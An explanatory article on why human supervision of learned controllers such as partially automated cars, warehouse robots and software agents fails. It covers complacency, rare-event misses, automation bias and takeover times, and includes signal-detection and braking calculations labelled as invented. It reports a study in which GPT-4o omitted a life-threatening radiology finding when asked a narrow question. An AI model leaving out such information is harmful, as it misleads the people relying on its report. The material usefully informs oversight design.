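# Human supervision of learned autonomous systems: how it fails and where safety effort belongs

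## Learned controllers, their supervisors and two kinds of error

In human supervision of a learned autonomous system, software trained on data runs a machine or a computer task while a person watches and steps in when the software goes wrong. Examples include cars that steer themselves on motorways and many drones, warehouse robots and software agents that edit files or make purchases for a user. Developers and regulators count on the person to catch faults that nobody found before release. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk. Gaube, Langer and colleagues wrote *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) partly in response to that requirement. They warn that such oversight fails easily: people miss wrong outputs, intervene without effect, and sometimes introduce errors of their own. They worry most about badly designed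 oversight, which leaves a person responsible for preventing harm without the power to prevent it.

### The learned controller

A controller is the part of a system that chooses its actions, such as how hard to brake, which way to turn or which command to run. In conventional control software, engineers write the rules. For example, the program for a factory cart may contain a line that cuts the motor whenever a sensor reports an obstacle within two metres. Anyone can read that line to find out what the cart will do when the sensor reports an obstacle at one and a half metres.

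A learned controller is software that chooses a system's actions wholly or partly through a model trained on data. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. Engineers supply examples, such as recordings of human drivers or labelled photographs, and an objective, a numerical score for how closely the model's output matches what they want. A training procedure adjusts the values in small steps to improve the score. Some controllers instead learn by trial and error, often in a simulator, from a score for the results of their actions.

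The behaviour therefore comes from the data and the objective, and no line of code states what the controller will do in a new situation. Engineers can test it only in the situations they think to include. They can edit a faulty hand-written rule, but correcting a faulty learned response usually requires new examples and more training, which may change the controller's behaviour elsewhere. These differences are a matter of degree, since large hand-written programs also surprise their programmers, and many vehicles and robots combine the two approaches, with a learned model that recognises people and a hand-written rule that brakes for them. Still, Gaube and colleagues list several reasons why AI systems are harder to oversee than older automation, including that they are probabilistic and opaque and that their performance can drift over time.

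A controller failure occurs when the learned controller acts, or fails to act, in a way that will cause harm unless something intervenes. This can happen without a malfunction. For example, software that does not recognise an overturned lorry may be working exactly as its developers built it.

### Four supervisory arrangements

The supervisor is the person whose job is to monitor a learned controller and intervene when it fails. Gaube and colleagues divide that job into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring succeeds only if the supervisor receives evidence of trouble, notices it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, the supervisor needs the authority and skill to act, and a useful action must still be possible. How well a job meets these conditions depends on what the supervisor can see and do, and how much time they have.

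The most familiar supervisor is the driver of a car with partial automation, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible for monitoring the road. The driver sees the road directly and can steer or brake at any moment. Taking direct control from the controller is called a takeover. Depending on traffic, the driver may have a second or less to take over, and may get no warning, because the controller cannot warn of a hazard it has not detected.

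Engineers and regulators place such cars on a scale of six levels, defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, with warnings and momentary help at most. A Level 1 feature takes sustained control of steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature controls both. Level 2 is the formal name for partial automation. At both levels the driver must supervise throughout. A Level 3 system does all the driving within its operating domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. The person in the seat must take over when the system requests it, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds afterward. A Level 4 system also has a limited domain but can bring the car to a stable stop without human help. A Level 5 system can do the same without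 the limit on its domain. The levels describe the role that the design assigns to the person, so a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver. Automatic emergency braking, which brakes when it predicts a collision, falls outside the scale because it acts only for a moment.

Level 2 and Level 3 require different kinds of attention. A Level 2 driver has to monitor both the road and the feature's performance, and cannot wait for an alert. A Level 3 user has to be receptive to a request to take over or to an obvious fault in the vehicle. SAE International illustrates the difference between monitoring and receptivity with a fire alarm, which a person can notice without having monitored it.

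A paid test operator in a prototype has the same seat, view and pedals as an ordinary driver, and no more time to react. But a company selects and trains the operator, sets the length of the shift, and decides whether a second person rides along. It may also ask the operator to record events on a screen, which takes attention away from the road. The controller is unfinished, and the company is testing it on the road partly to find out where it fails.

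Remote workers see the scene through cameras and other sensors, over a network link that adds delay. SAE International distinguishes two jobs they may do. In remote driving, the worker brakes, steers and accelerates in real time, and so has the few seconds a driver would have, minus the delay. In remote assistance, the worker answers questions or suggests actions while the vehicle continues to drive itself. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, identifies an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. The assistant has time to think while the vehicle is stopped, but the wait holds up passengers and traffic. SAE defines remote assistance as a response to situations that the system cannot manage, which in practice means situations the software has flagged. If the controller mistakes a hazard for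 open road, it does not request the assistant's help.

The fourth supervisor reviews the actions of a software agent, a program that carries out a task in several steps by running commands, changing files or calling other services. The reviewer reads the proposed command or a summary of it, then approves, refuses or amends it while the agent waits. Time pressure comes from the queue of requests, since an agent may ask for approval dozens of times in an afternoon. The harder part is judging from a line of text what an action will do, when some actions, such as deleting a database or sending a payment, may be impossible to reverse. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems in which several agents interact.

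### Active and latent errors

When one of these arrangements ends in an injury, the supervisor's mistake is usually the easiest to find. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, gave safety researchers terms for the mistakes that lie behind it. In the chapter *Latent errors and systems disasters* of his book *Human Error* (1990), he distinguished active errors, whose effects appear almost immediately, from latent errors, whose effects may lie dormant for a long time until they combine with other factors to breach a system's defences. Active errors are generally made by people in direct contact with the system, such as pilots, ships' officers and control room crews. Latent errors come mostly from people removed from the controls in both time and space, such as designers, managers and maintenance staff. Reason credited the idea to earlier work by Jens Rasmussen and O. M.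 Pedersen, although others often name him as its originator.

Both kinds of error contributed to the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open. Reason (1990) recounts in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* that the crew left the doors open by oversight. The crew was also overworked and short of people, and management was pressing it hard to keep to the sailing schedule. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality gives a smaller example in its glossary entry *Latent Error (or Latent Condition)*. Someone makes an active error by programming an intravenous pump wrongly. The latent error is the hospital's use of several different types of pump, which makes programming mistakes more likely.

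With a learned controller, some of the latent errors are in the training data. Suppose a robot carries shelving along warehouse aisles, and its controller relies on a learned model to detect people. The engineers trained the model on thousands of images of workers standing and walking, but none of workers kneeling. This makes no difference for eight months, until a worker kneels in an aisle to pick up a dropped box. The model does not detect the worker, and the robot keeps moving. The supervisor, who monitors twelve robots on screens, is looking at another one and presses the stop button two seconds late. The robot breaks the worker's ankle.

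The late press is an active error because its effect was immediate. The lack of kneeling workers in the training images is a latent error that had been in the system since before the robot arrived, and the decision to give one person twelve robots is another. The robot's movement is a controller failure, through which the gap in the images took effect. It is neither an active nor a latent error, because Reason's categories cover human mistakes. The robot would probably have stopped by itself if the training images had included kneeling workers, and a quicker press would have stopped it even without them. Reason likewise describes each cause of the disasters he studied as necessary but not sufficient.

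The distinction between active and latent errors concerns when and where someone made an error, not who is to blame. Reason defines latent errors by their timing: they are present well before any recognisable accident sequence begins. A supervisor with twelve screens may have done her job as well as anyone could. The engineers may have been careless, or they may have had a delivery date to meet and sampled a month of ordinary footage in which almost nobody knelt, with no particular reason to look for more. That was an ordinary design decision at the time. People in the same job can also make both kinds of error. A test operator who brakes too late makes an active error, and the same operator can create a latent one for the next crew by leaving a near miss out of the shift report.

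Reason changed his terms to allow for this. According to Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, he replaced "latent errors" with "latent conditions" on the advice of John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer who had worked with him on his accident models. Wreathall argued that a decision can create a dangerous condition without being an error. Reason's *Human error* (2000), an article for doctors, popularised his "Swiss cheese" picture of accidents as hazards passing through holes in successive defences. It also says that the decisions behind latent conditions "may be mistaken, but they need not be". Both terms are still in use, and the US agency's glossary treats them as equivalent. "Latent error" is therefore best read broadly, as including choices that a competent person could have defended at the time.

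### Which to fix first

Reason argued in 1990 that specialists would gain more by finding and removing latent failures than by trying to prevent active ones. He noted that nobody can predict every slip that might set off an accident, but someone who knows a system and has access to it can inspect it for weaknesses in advance. He also argued that a general failure such as poor training can produce many particular ones, so correcting it removes a whole class of future mistakes, while a measure against one specific unsafe act removes only that act. In the warehouse, a better set of images would protect kneeling workers in every aisle and on every shift, whereas a reprimand would affect only one supervisor.

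His figures came from nuclear power. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, had analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. It classed 52% of them as human performance problems and 33% as design deficiencies. Reason calculated that operators had initiated only about 8% of the total. That figure depends heavily on how the analysts classified the causes. It matches the share filed under failure to follow procedures (16% of the 52%), which suggests that they attributed an operator's mistake to the organisation whenever they traced it to poor training or a bad manual. The reports also describe trained crews in plants with many safeguards, whose situation is very different from that of a private motorist supervising a car.

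Reason himself called the terms of his theory "unacceptably vague" and conceded that it would fail if investigators could recognise latent failures only after an accident. Young, Shorrock and colleagues later complained in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?* (2004) that the popularity of Reason's model among accident investigators had led to a "tenacious and dogmatic search for latent conditions".

Deciding where to spend safety effort on a learned controller involves more than choosing between active and latent errors. Harm requires an unhandled failure, a controller failure that neither the supervisor nor any automatic backup corrects. Better training data makes controller failures rarer. Other measures reduce the miss probability, the chance that the supervisor does not correct a given controller failure in time. Many of these correct a latent error in the supervisor's job, for example by assigning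 six robots to each person instead of twelve. A count of root causes cannot rank such measures, because a common cause may be more expensive to remove than a rare one. When both kinds of error are present, which one a developer, employer or regulator with a limited budget should fix first depends on how much harm each available remedy would prevent for its cost.

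## Why supervisors stop noticing failures

The probability that a supervisor misses a failure depends on the job as well as the person. A supervisor who catches most of the faults in a controller that fails every few minutes may overlook the only fault another controller produces in a year. Psychologists began studying this decades before self-driving cars, and they have identified several causes that are easy to confuse. Attention fades during a long, quiet watch. People check a machine less once it has worked for a while, accept its wrong answers, and lose skills they no longer use. Even an observer without these weaknesses needs stronger evidence to report a rare event than a common one.

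### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the difficulty in industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that engineers often see the human operator as unreliable and try to design the operator out. But they cannot automate everything, so they leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that they could not work out how to automate. These usually include watching the automation and taking over when something goes wrong.

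Engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than a person, and then ask a person to check that it is doing the job properly. The computer can weigh more variables than the operator can, and faster, so nobody can verify each decision as it makes it. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge argued that if human judgement was too poor for the original task, it is a strange standard for checking the computer. Drivers are better placed than her operators because they can compare what the car does with what they see through the windscreen. A doctor reviewing a learned model's reading of a scan is closer to the operators' position.

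An operator who controls a plant by hand keeps an up-to-date mental picture of its state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build up that picture. Someone who has only been monitoring does not have it when the alarm sounds. The automation may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, which holds the readings steady until the controller can no longer keep up. A car that steers against a slowly deflating tyre would hide the leak from its driver in the same way. Bainbridge therefore argued that automatic systems should fail obviously.

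Bainbridge's last irony is that the best automation may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators who rarely have to help a system no longer learn how to do so through everyday work. She based her arguments on experience of industrial plants and a small number of earlier studies. She ran no experiment of her own for the paper, but other researchers have tested several of its claims.

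### Fading attention and reduced checking

Vigilance decline means that people get worse at detecting rare signals as a watch goes on. Bainbridge cited studies Mackworth published in 1950 to claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm must do the basic monitoring, and then asked who would notice when the alarm broke. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Researchers have since observed vigilance decline in cyber intrusion detection, semi-automated train operation and industrial process control.

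The half-hour figure does not apply directly to a car. A driver on a motorway has plenty of movement to watch, but the controller failures that the driver is supposed to catch are rare.

Automation complacency is the reduced checking of a system that has usually worked, and it can occur while a person is wide awake and busy. The best-known demonstration used a simplified flight simulator on a desktop computer. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 adults did three tasks at once. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks, and supervised an automatic routine that monitored four gauges and corrected any that drifted out of place. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute block. When the routine missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice it and press a key. The researchers warned everyone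 that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it, but also told them to concentrate on the two manual tasks.

For the constant group, the automatic routine caught the same share of malfunctions in every block, 14 of 16 for half of the group and 9 of 16 for the other half. For the alternating group, its reliability switched between those two levels every ten minutes. From the second block onward, the alternating group caught significantly more of the failures. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. The two groups had performed equally well when they watched the gauges without help, and they did not differ in reaction time or on the joystick and fuel tasks. When the researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never caught up.

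*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 participants. Participants whose automation had constant reliability became substantially worse at detecting its failures after about 20 minutes. But when watching the gauges was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability was constant. The failures were therefore visible to anyone who looked, and the simplest explanation for the misses is that people with other work to do had stopped checking the gauges often enough.

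In these results, participants' ability to spot the automation's failures depended on whether its reliability stayed constant. Those whose routine caught 56% of malfunctions did no better than those whose routine caught 87.5%, so the results do not show that more reliable automation makes people more complacent. Even the better routine failed twice every ten minutes, far more often than buyers would accept in a car. Parasuraman and colleagues thought complacency could limit performance after a total breakdown even at reliability between 99% and 100%, but they did not test that range.

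Knowing about the problem does not prevent it. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) recount how Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, test-drove Autopilot, the company's partial automation, in the weeks before the first fatal American crash involving it, in 2016. In an email afterwards, McNeill admitted becoming so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls, and added that he knew this was not a recommended use. They also cite research in which untrained drivers began to misuse or misunderstand driver assistance after only a few trips. In another study they cite, drivers who started with a more capable system tended to extend the same trust to others that might be less capable.

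### Wrong advice and lost skill

A complacent supervisor fails to check the machine, while a supervisor with automation bias follows a wrong answer from it. Kahn and colleagues use "automation bias" for both, and distinguish errors of omission (doing nothing because the automation raised no alert) from errors of commission (following an incorrect direction). The distinction matters because a remedy that makes people look more often may do little for someone who looks and then defers.

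Deference to software can be extreme even when no AI is involved. Faulty records from the UK Post Office's accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. As Kahn and colleagues point out, officials preferred to believe that hundreds of them were thieves rather than accept that the software was wrong.

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians read chest X-rays with advice provided. Those who received inaccurate advice performed roughly 40% worse than those who received accurate advice, and the effect was similar in size whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI system or a human colleague. The physicians gave too much weight to the advice regardless of its labeled source, and a learned system can give the same wrong advice to every hospital that uses it.

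Loss of skill works more slowly. Bainbridge described how an experienced process operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new target with a few actions, while an inexperienced operator makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when. After months of monitoring, a once-skilled operator may control the plant like a beginner. This also makes failures harder to recognise, because the operator cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction.

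Knowledge fades when people rarely use it. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Drivers who have used partial automation since they passed their test could lack manual skills in the same way. This extrapolates from her argument, since she wrote about industrial operators and did not measure how fast their skills declined.

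### Rare events

A more basic obstacle is that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered, overlapping images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The task was otherwise the same. Participants almost never reported a tool that was not there.

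Part of this is haste. When observers are allowed to correct their last answer, they catch some of their misses, which suggests that they saw the target just after pressing the wrong key. But Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that professional baggage screeners also miss rare targets. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested mammography readers on the same cancers in two settings. The readers missed 30% in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% when cancers were common, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a report on the trade site HealthManagement.

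How often people miss a target depends on how common that kind of target is, as well as on how common targets are overall. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from a game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found 27% of those rare items, against 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had also had less practice with the rarest items, and some may have been harder to see. However, *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports a laboratory experiment in which two kinds of target took turns being the rarer one, and participants missed more of whichever kind was rarer.

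A learned controller can fail in different ways, and experience with one kind of failure may not prepare a supervisor for another. A driver may correct a car's poor lane position several times a week and still be unready for its first failure to recognise an overturned lorry.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of uncertain judgements, shows why rarity has this effect even on someone who reasons without error. Suppose a driver supervises a car that normally brakes for stopped traffic. Each time the car approaches a queue, the driver must decide whether the car is about to brake or has failed to recognise the queue. The driver's evidence is how late the braking seems, which is ambiguous because the car sometimes brakes late when nothing is wrong.

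The number x is the strength of that evidence on one approach. When the controller is working, x follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When it has failed, the curve has the same spread but a higher mean, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). This mean, called sensitivity, measures how well the evidence separates failures from normal operation, and here it is 2.5. The driver brakes whenever x exceeds a criterion, c. A false alarm is braking when the car would have stopped by itself, and a miss is failing to brake when it would not have stopped.

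An ideal observer acts as soon as waiting has the higher expected cost. If p is the share of approaches on which the controller fails, that happens when

p × f₁(x) × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × f₀(x) × cost of a false alarm,

where f₁(x) and f₀(x) are the heights of the failure curve and the normal curve at x. For two bell curves of equal width, the ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) is exp(d′x − d′²/2). Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the criterion:

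c = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[ ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ]

The miss probability is Φ(c − d′), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

If half of the approaches are failures and the two errors are equally serious, the logarithm is zero, the criterion is 1.25, and the observer misses about 11% of failures (Φ(−1.25)). If 1% are failures, the logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, the criterion rises to 3.09, and the observer misses about 72% (Φ(0.59)). The table gives other cases.

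| Approaches on which the controller fails | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Criterion | Miss probability | False alarms, as a share of normal approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.25 | 11% | 11% |
| 10% | 1 | 2.13 | 36% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 1 | 3.09 | 72% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 4.01 | 93% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 100 | 1.25 | 11% | 11% |

The observer is equally alert and sees equally well in every row, but demands a different amount of evidence before acting. If a miss and a false alarm (a needless braking) are equally bad, the strict criterion is the right one. In 10,000 approaches with 100 failures, it produces 72 misses and about 10 false alarms. A criterion of 1.25 would cut the misses to 11 but raise the false alarms to about 1,050.

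If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the lenient criterion becomes the better one. Measured in needless brakings, the total harm is now about 7,200 under the strict criterion and about 2,100 under the lenient one. The ideal observer therefore returns to the lenient criterion, missing about 11% of failures, and more than nine in ten of its interventions are unnecessary.

Telling the driver to try harder changes these figures only if it changes the criterion or the sensitivity. Higher sensitivity helps, but the gain has to be large. If 1% of cases are failures, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the driver still misses 51% of failures after d′ rises from 2.5 to 3. Getting back to 11% would take a d′ of about 4.5.

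The table also shows that a more reliable controller can be safer even when the observer misses a larger share of its failures. When failures fall from 10% of approaches to 1%, the ideal observer's misses fall from about 355 in 10,000 approaches to 72. A tenfold gain in reliability therefore reduces misses only about fivefold, which matters when a developer decides how much to spend on reliability.

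### Whether people behave like the ideal observer

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, varied how often targets appeared. When targets were rare, observers required more evidence before reporting one, and they missed more of them. They also gave up sooner on images in which they had found nothing. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not vary with target frequency. A supervisor who rarely sees failures may therefore require more evidence before reporting one and spend less time looking.

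Attempts to undo the effect support the claim that effort alone does not remove it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Making people answer more slowly did not help them detect more rare targets, and neither did having two people search together. The only remedy that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly. It also produced more false alarms, as one would expect if it made people more willing to report a target.

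People may set their criterion by a cruder rule than weighing how bad each kind of error would be. *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* proposes that observers try to make about as many misses as false alarms. In the invented example with failures at 1%, that rule would give a miss probability of about 52%, lower than the ideal observer's but still very high. Participants detected more targets when false feedback changed how many misses they believed they had made.

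When targets become rare, people can become either stricter or more lenient about what counts as one. In some experiments, people sorting coloured dots or threatening faces began to count more doubtful cases as targets when true targets became scarce. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) examines whether feedback determines the direction of the shift.

When a driver waits and the car brakes, the driver learns that waiting was fine, but a driver who brakes first doesn't find out whether the car would have stopped. In ordinary use, drivers therefore keep seeing evidence that it is safe to wait, and they learn otherwise only from a near miss or a crash. This follows from how the task works, not from an experiment on drivers. It suggests that drivers may not adopt the lenient criterion, braking on weak evidence of danger, even though they know that a crash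 is far worse than a needless touch of the brake.

### More automation and worse recovery

Automation can also take over more of the work without becoming more reliable. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. A system that only filters or interprets information has a low degree, and one that also chooses and carries out the action has a high degree. Because the studies reported results in different ways, the researchers ranked the conditions within each study and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A higher degree of automation was associated with better performance when everything worked (+0.51, 16 studies) but worse performance when the automation failed and people had to do the task themselves (−0.34, nine studies).

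The contrast was sharper in six experiments that compared aids for interpreting information with aids that selected an action. The correlations were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown, although only two of the six seem to have measured breakdowns. Partial automation in cars selects and carries out actions, so it is the riskier kind. But the breakdowns in these studies were complete, which makes them easier to notice than a car overlooking one pedestrian. The results are therefore better evidence about recovering from a failure than about detecting it.

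Jamieson and Skraaning accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose their studies reasonably, but doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex work. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should base design principles on observing real settings. The objection has some force, because 14 of the 18 studies used students as participants.

### Drivers in real traffic

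Evidence from driving is less uniform than the laboratory results suggest. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe the earlier literature on partial automation as mixed. Some studies found that it left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some, but not all, reported that drivers glanced away from the road much more.

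One likely reason is that drivers use their spare attention differently. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, concluded that drivers who take up other tasks under automation know less about the situation around them than they do when driving manually. That fits the simulator experiment with the gauges, where people missed failures when they had other work and caught them when they did not. Drivers who keep watching the road may supervise well for a long time, and a study that recruits motivated volunteers for an hour, with a researcher in the car, will tend to find such drivers.

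Glances and workload are also indirect measures of the probability that a supervisor misses a failure, which is hard to measure directly on the road because failures are so rare. A driver who often looks away may happen to be watching the road during the only failure of the year, while one who stares at the road may still miss it. Shin describes an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for lung nodules failed to report a matchbook-sized picture of a gorilla in the image, though many of them had looked straight at it.

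### From gauges to learned controllers

The main experiments on complacency and rare targets did not test a controller that had learned from data. The simulator's automatic routine followed a script, and the baggage and mammography studies had no controller. Applying their findings to learned controllers therefore requires inference, which is stronger for some findings than for others.

The rarity effect, in which people miss more events when those events are rare, has the strongest case for applying to supervisors of learned systems. It depends on how often an event occurs and what the observer learns afterwards, not on the kind of software, and it appears in both novices and professionals. However, Paavola and Moore (2025), in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, note that standard studies use still images in separate trials of about two seconds,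 whereas a lifeguard watches a moving scene continuously. A supervisor's job is more like the lifeguard's. Researchers have found the effect in moving displays too, but *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes it there to a mechanism other than giving up too soon. A remedy that makes people search longer might therefore help a driver less than a baggage screener.

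Complacency should also carry over to learned systems, since it develops when a system has been working well and other tasks compete for the supervisor's attention. In the simulator, the green "OK" light above the gauges stayed on when the automatic routine missed a malfunction. A learned controller's display would likewise not show a hazard that the controller had failed to detect.

Shin's tests of AI models show that a learned system can omit information its supervisor needs. He gave models written radiology cases that contained a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, mentioned the life-threatening finding almost every time when asked for all significant findings, but in only 8% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. Other models did better, and one reliably reported safety problems despite the narrow request. Shin argues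 that such omissions and the complacency of the person reading the report can compound each other. This is plausible, but he did not test it with human readers.

Controllers that learn from data also fail unevenly. The simulator's malfunctions came at unpredictable intervals, whereas a learned model may fail repeatedly in one condition, such as low sun, and rarely in others. A supervisor who knows the pattern can be ready for it, so training may help more than the gauge experiment suggests. But retraining the model can change the pattern. The people who stayed alert in the simulator had seen the automation get better or worse every ten minutes, but a driver whose car receives a software update overnight may see no difference the next morning and keep trusting it based on how the old version performed.

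## Taking over in time

A driver can be awake, watching the road, and notice a hazard, yet still act too late or not at all. Reduced noticing therefore explains only some of the cases in which supervisors fail to correct the system. The rest depend on what happens between the driver first seeing the hazard and using the controls effectively, and on how much road is left by then.

### The four steps of an intervention

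Suppose a driver is using partial automation behind a van on a motorway. The van changes lane and reveals a stopped car, which the controller does not detect. To avoid a crash, the driver has to see the stopped car, recognise that the controller will not brake for it, decide whether to brake or steer, and do so firmly enough. These steps can overlap, since a wary driver may grip the wheel before deciding whether to turn it, but they must all fit within the same few seconds.

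*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of people taking over from automation at Level 2 or higher. It defined takeover time as the time from a request to take over, or a critical event on the road, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. Nearly all of the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. Where a study compared two conditions, Zhang and colleagues calculated the difference in average takeover time between them.

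Drivers take longer to take over when their eyes are off the road. Those whose eyes had been closed took 1.19 seconds longer than alert drivers with nothing else to do, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. People responded 1.41 seconds faster to an audible alarm than to a purely visual one, presumably because they had to be looking at the display to notice the latter. The figures for closed eyes and for alarms each come from five or fewer studies.

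Recognising that the controller will not act depends on what the driver expects of it. Experience of a failure helps. In one experiment, people were a second faster at their second takeover than at their first, although some of that gain probably came from choosing a response faster. Drivers on public roads rarely get this practice, so an experiment that averages several takeovers per person will make people look quicker than they would be at their first takeover on the road.

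Other traffic makes it harder to choose a response, because the driver has to check whether a lane is free before swerving into it. Traffic added about half a second to takeover time. Carrying out the response is harder when the driver's hands are busy. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds, though part of this may be time spent looking up from the screen.

Takeover time ends when the driver first moves the wheel or a pedal, so it doesn't show whether the driver then brakes hard enough. The meta-analysis covered how quickly drivers took over but not how well, as Martens and Zhang noted in their slides about it, *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020).

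### The spread of takeover times

The 129 studies yielded 520 group averages of takeover times from 4,556 participants. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Individual drivers vary even more, because each figure is an average over a group. Groups with longer averages also had a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82), so conditions that slow the typical driver tend to make some drivers very slow. Martens and Zhang described collisions as outliers in this distribution, which makes an average a poor guide to safety.

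How long drivers take to resume control depends partly on how long they think they have. In the experiment with the slowest average, drivers had a 60-second countdown. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reviewed 25 earlier studies. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of that review, drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds when they had three seconds to take over, and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. Takeover times therefore reflect how motivated drivers are to hurry as well as how fast they can respond, and Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates the two.

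Eriksson and Stanton also asked 26 people in a simulator to take over at 70 mph with no danger ahead. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to respond. Drivers who had been busy with another task were slower and less consistent. Because the drivers had no need to hurry, the slowest response doesn't show how long that person would need in an emergency.

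The time a driver needs to take over still matters when a Level 3 car is approaching the end of its operating domain and must request help early enough. Zhang and colleagues summarise earlier reviews, one of which judged less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, while another considered ten seconds adequate. Ten seconds would not have been enough for the slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers. Stanton says in The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* that designers should accommodate the full range of response times, not the mean or median.

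### A stopped car at 150 metres

On a motorway, a driver may have far less than ten seconds. Suppose a car with partial automation is travelling at 33.4 m/s (about 120 km/h, or 75 mph) when a stopped car becomes visible 150 metres ahead, a hazard much like those in the fatal 2024 crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. A car that slows at a constant rate a from speed v needs v²/2a metres to stop. At 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, that comes to 33.4²/14, or about 80 metres. The car covers the other 70 metres in about 2.1 seconds, and by then the driver must have started to brake. If the hazard becomes visible at distance d, the general formula is:

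time available = d/v − v/(2a)

Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations. In this example, a driver who takes that long hits the stopped car at about 30 km/h, while one who takes 2.72 seconds, the average across all situations, hits it at about 61 km/h. The extra half second matters this much because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last part of its stopping distance.

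Estimating how many drivers would take over too late requires a distribution of individual response times. The table below assumes a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a mean of 2.25 seconds and a standard deviation of one second. The standard deviation is invented, because the pooled figures describe differences between groups rather than between individual drivers.

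| Speed | Braking distance | Time before braking must start | Drivers who start too late | Impact speed if the driver takes 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 80 m | 2.1 s | 48% | 107 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 55 m | 3.4 s | 12% | 55 km/h |
| 90 km/h | 45 m | 4.2 s | 5% | none |
| 72 km/h | 29 m | 6.1 s | 0.5% | none |

Slowing from 120 to 90 km/h doubles the time available to take over, because the car takes longer to cover each metre and needs fewer metres to stop. Seeing farther ahead also gives more time. A remote driver would lose some of that time to communication delay.

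The calculation is too pessimistic for a driver who can swerve into an empty lane, since at motorway speed a swerve can begin later than braking to a full stop. But it is too optimistic in that the distribution assumes everyone brakes eventually and takes its mean from experiments in which most drivers received an alarm. Lower speed helps a driver much less if they keep waiting for the car to brake.

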